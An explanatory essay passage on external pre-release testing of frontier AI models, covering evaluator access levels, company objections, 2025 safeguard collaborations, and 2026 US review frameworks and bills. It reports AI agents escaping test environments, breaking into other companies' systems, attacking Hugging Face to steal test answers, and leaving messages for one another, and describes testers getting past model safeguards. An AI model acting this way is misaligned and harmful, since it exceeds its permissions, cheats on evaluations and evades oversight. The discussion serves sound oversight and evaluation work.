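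He could have given the same answer whether all four companies had shared their models or none had. Such silence is hard to interpret, as two cases at Google show. Google did not say which outside groups had tested Gemini Ultra, and it came to light only about a year later that a government body had tested it. Google also declined to answer questions about Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in that case the British institute had received no access before release.

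Published test results may be incomplete. The Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI has the final say over which of an outside tester's findings appear in its safety reports. UK AISI often keeps its results private, and TIME found that the institute often did not disclose whether a company had acted on them.

A public list can also give a company too much credit. When Google answered the lawmakers, its spokesperson told TIME that its models undergo rigorous checks "including by UK AISI" as part of development, and that this was true of Gemini 2.5. If Google had not also disclosed the date, a reader could easily have counted that as a test before release.

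## Should outside testing before release be standard?

Stein-Perlman argued on the AI Lab Watch blog that outside evaluators can improve a company's own assessment of the risks, and that if they are allowed to publish their results, the public can hold the company to account. Neither reason for outside testing depends on what the companies promised at Bletchley.

The second benefit depends on the results being published. A tester who reports only to the company can still help it fix a fault, but nobody outside will know whether the company fixed it before releasing the model.

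### Why testers need more access than users

If a tester using the ordinary product gets working instructions for a weapon, a user can get them too. A test that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because users may later succeed where the testers failed. Stein-Perlman wanted to give testers an advantage that users lack, so that if the testers still found nothing, users would be less likely to find anything.

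Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its new model could plan an attack on a water plant's control system. A tester gets the public version, which refuses almost everything on the subject. Even if the model has the skill, the tester has only a 5% chance of getting past the refusals in the time allowed. The tester finds nothing, but that was likely either way, so the company should lower its estimate only to about 49%.

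A second tester gets a helpful-only model with no filters. Because this model doesn't refuse, the tester has an 80% chance of detecting the skill if it exists, so finding nothing should lower the estimated probability that it exists from 50% to about 17%. The figures are invented, but finding nothing is always weak evidence when refusals would have hidden the skill.

If the second tester does find the skill, the company may still be able to release the model safely, provided its safeguards work. In a footnote, Stein-Perlman suggested that the company should either switch off each safeguard for the testers or make it an explicit part of its safety case, the argument that the release is safe. A company that left refusals on during a biology test would have to claim that users could not get around them, and defend that claim. Otherwise, he argued, it would be obstructing the testers with protections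 that would fail against a sophisticated attacker.

In the joint test of October 2024, British testers routinely got past the safeguards on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic could hardly have called those safeguards reliable, so under the rule it should have switched them off for any test of dangerous skills.

Stein-Perlman thought that testers also needed deep access to assess the danger from theft, because a thief with the weights could remove every safeguard.

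### What he asked for

In September 2024, Stein-Perlman asked companies to offer four evaluators access to their models before release: UK AISI, US AISI, METR and Apollo Research. He said the evaluators should get at least a helpful-only model without filters, almost as capable as the final one, and be free to publish their results. He thought this would have few downsides for the companies, except perhaps embarrassment if an evaluator reported that a model had misbehaved.

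This was a modest request by the standards of later research. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths of access:

- black-box access, in which testers can only question the model and read what it writes;
- grey-box access, which adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and the ability to fine-tune it;
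- white-box access, which gives a full view of those workings and more control over training.

They count access to a helpful-only model with its filters off as black-box access, the shallowest of their three levels. Stein-Perlman's minimum therefore falls in that level, and the fine-tuning he treated as a bonus falls in the second.

### The companies' objections

Anthropic said its work with METR had required "significant science and engineering support on our end", without explaining why. Stein-Perlman accepted that deep access or close technical help might be difficult to provide, but he did not see why it would be hard to let a tester send questions to a model over an ordinary connection.

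A commenter who appeared to have worked on METR's side gave a mundane explanation. Anthropic was rebuilding the systems that ran its models while METR wanted fast, uninterrupted access, and both organisations kept changing their contacts. Once a company had the arrangements in place, the commenter said, it could give access by clicking a button. The commenter proposed that whenever ten people at a company could use a model, at least one person at METR should have access too.

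This is one person's recollection, but it makes the engineering objection look weak for basic access. Deep access does take work. OpenAI built special configurations for UK AISI in 2025, and Charnock and colleagues accept that such work can strain a company's staff. They suggest companies appoint one person to manage each evaluation and use standard terms, so they spend less time negotiating.

Leaks are a more serious worry. Stein-Perlman conceded that early access could expose release dates, product features and a model's abilities. Charnock and colleagues add that a tester who works with several companies could carry technical knowledge from one to another, and that a malicious tester could misuse a helpful-only model. They think companies can manage these risks by using temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements, recording what testers do, and keeping the weights on their own computers.

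Two of those remedies could undermine the testing. A broad confidentiality agreement would stop testers from publishing, so it should cover trade secrets but not the results. Detailed records would conflict with the arrangement under which companies keep no logs of UK AISI's tests.

Another commenter on the blog had asked someone at a leading company about outside evaluators, and reported being told that they were "very slow" and that the company was far better at drawing out its models' abilities. This may well be true, since the company's staff have more time with the model and know it better. But a company can share its techniques with the testers. In 2024 Stein-Perlman thought that the techniques companies used in these tests were quite basic, and that they had no powerful secret methods to protect. Even a weaker tester is useful, because it has no financial stake in the release.

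Some outside tests have caused harm. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 that an outside firm, Irregular, had set up incorrectly. The model reached the internet, broke into another company's systems and made unauthorised changes. UK AISI's tests that summer led to the 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents. These incidents are good reasons to require secure test environments, but not to leave testing to the companies, since models also escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic.

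In 2024, Nick Clegg of Meta complained about having to satisfy every jurisdiction separately. If a dozen governments each wanted several weeks with a model, a company could reasonably refuse some of them. Stein-Perlman's list included only two government bodies, and later that year the two coordinated their tests and gave a company their findings before release. Joint testing would not help if a government insisted on its own tests for security reasons, but it answers most of the objection for now.

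### Danger before release

METR raised a different problem, which is that testing a model shortly before its public launch comes too late for some risks. Before a company releases a model, thieves can steal it, employees can misuse it, and the model itself may pursue unintended goals while the company is using it internally. METR recommended testing earlier, at the latest before widespread use inside the company, along with better security and more openness about unreleased models.

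In his May 2024 post, Stein-Perlman wrote that some testing should take place during training and before internal use. By September he was matching the timing to the danger, with tests during training for theft, before internal use for models that might scheme to gain power, and before public release for misuse by customers.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to the Center for AI Safety, agents in different tests had been leaving messages for one another since May. Nolan reported that an unreleased model was involved, so a test timed to its public launch would have come after the attack.

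METR still called testing before release likely necessary, though not sufficient by itself. Its argument supports adding earlier tests to Stein-Perlman's request, and he had already agreed that they were needed.

### His own doubts

AI Lab Watch's *What AI companies should do* lists steps that Stein-Perlman thought a responsible company should take even if its competitors did not. In the first footnote, he said he was less confident about accountability for risk assessment, which might achieve little if only one company did it, and about preventing misuse, because he thought misuse had some good indirect effects. He did not explain these effects, but he may have meant that small incidents could prompt precautions against larger ones.

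Both exceptions affect outside testing, since the post lists access for evaluators under misuse and reports by outside auditors under accountability. Stein-Perlman was therefore less sure of this request than of most others on his list.

Stein-Perlman's doubt about companies acting alone is partly an argument for making testing standard. A company that lets outsiders publish bad results risks embarrassment and delay, which a rival that shares nothing avoids. If every company had to share its models, none would be at a disadvantage for doing so.

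Companies could also agree not to release a model until an outside evaluation had shown it to be safe. Stein-Perlman thought they were unlikely to accept this for any meaningful test unless regulation forced them to.

### What deep access found in 2025

The best evidence for deep access comes from two accounts the companies published in September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave both institutes versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. The institutes also received documents about its safeguards and could see how its filters scored their attempts to get past them.

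The testers found several kinds of weakness, some before deployment and some after. Anthropic patched some of them, and in one case it restructured the whole safeguard because the testers had exposed a general flaw that a single patch would not have fixed. Anthropic did not say how many weaknesses the testers found, but it concluded that deeper access had let them make more sophisticated discoveries.

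OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that more than a dozen reports from UK AISI led OpenAI to change its products, rule enforcement, and the training of its filters. The work began in May and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and the institute would try again. According to OpenAI, the institute thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end.

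The two flaws CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent are less clearly a success for testing before release. CAISI had early access, but it also tested the product after release and may have found the flaws then. CAISI first thought attackers could not use the flaws, but further work produced an attack that succeeded about half the time. A tester with only a few days might therefore have stopped at the wrong conclusion.

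The companies chose which results to publish, although the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both gave it in-depth access. Neither company compared the results with those of testers who had shallow access. OpenAI also acknowledged that real attackers, who lack the institute's access, would have found some of the failures much harder to discover. Some of the dozen or so reports may therefore have been less urgent than the number suggests.

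Most of this work tested the models' safeguards. It is good evidence that outsiders with deep access can improve safeguards, but neither account describes an outside test of dangerous skills that delayed or stopped a release. OpenAI also concluded that ongoing work with testers could be more valuable than a single evaluation before release, which goes beyond what Stein-Perlman requested.

### How long testers get

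In a study published in January 2026, Charnock and colleagues reviewed existing research and AI companies' evaluation reports. They found that outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations.

According to the study, testers given one to three weeks often find only obvious weaknesses. They usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed. A short deadline can therefore waste much of the advantage of a helpful-only model, because testers may never get it to perform at its best. More time also reduces false alarms, which companies should welcome.

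Longer tests have drawbacks too. They can delay a release and take up staff time at the company, and the model may change so much during testing that the results no longer apply to the released version. Earlier access would reduce the delay but leave more time for the model to change, so testers would still need to briefly check the final version.

### Voluntary and required testing in late 2026

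In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary review of the most capable models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Officials presented the finished framework to the major companies on 4 August. A company may submit a model for up to 30 days of review before release, roughly as long as the European Code recommends.

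The framework is weaker in other respects. According to the Center for AI Safety, the reviews cover cyber capabilities, which would leave out biological weapons. Nolan reported that officials had not clearly defined which models were covered, and that models with downloadable weights appeared to be exempt. A report a week later said that the White House planned to include those models once they became capable enough.

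The framework may also be less voluntary than it sounds. The Center for AI Safety suggested that the government might enforce it as mandatory, since officials had already tried several times to restrict access to particular models. A company that expects trouble if it refuses has a strong reason to take part, but this pressure gives the public no rule for judging the company or the government.

Secrecy is the main problem for Stein-Perlman's argument. The White House had still not published its framework for testing AI models by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the American centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) added that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White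 House office. It called the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, so the government has apparently renamed it again. Companies may still learn a lot from the reviews, but the public gets little of the accountability he wanted.

Under a separate White House agreement, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have each agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. Stein-Perlman had proposed a more demanding arrangement, in which auditors would publish their main concerns and an overall estimate of the risk.

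The European Code is firmer about time than about access. It requires companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not explain what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a major jump in ability might call for white-box access. Signing the Code is voluntary and is one way to comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

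*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined an American proposal from the same year that would require CAISI evaluations before release. CAISI could not block a model, and a company could release it if the evaluation missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release. It would still address Stein-Perlman's worry about one company acting alone, because every developer it covered would have to take part.

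By December members of Congress had gone further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, described three bills that would give the government power to block dangerous models. None had become law:

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with supporters from both parties, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or public use.
- The MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model before release and rely on independent organisations to test it.
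- The FRONTIER Act would also use independent organisations, but it sets no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting METR's concern, because its tests would take place before a company used a model internally. All three bills would provide the legal force Stein-Perlman thought a binding veto needed. But in 2024 he did not believe any existing evaluation was good enough to impose on companies, and a poor test does more damage when the government can block a release because of it. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Evaluators could improve their tests in that time, but companies would also release many more models.
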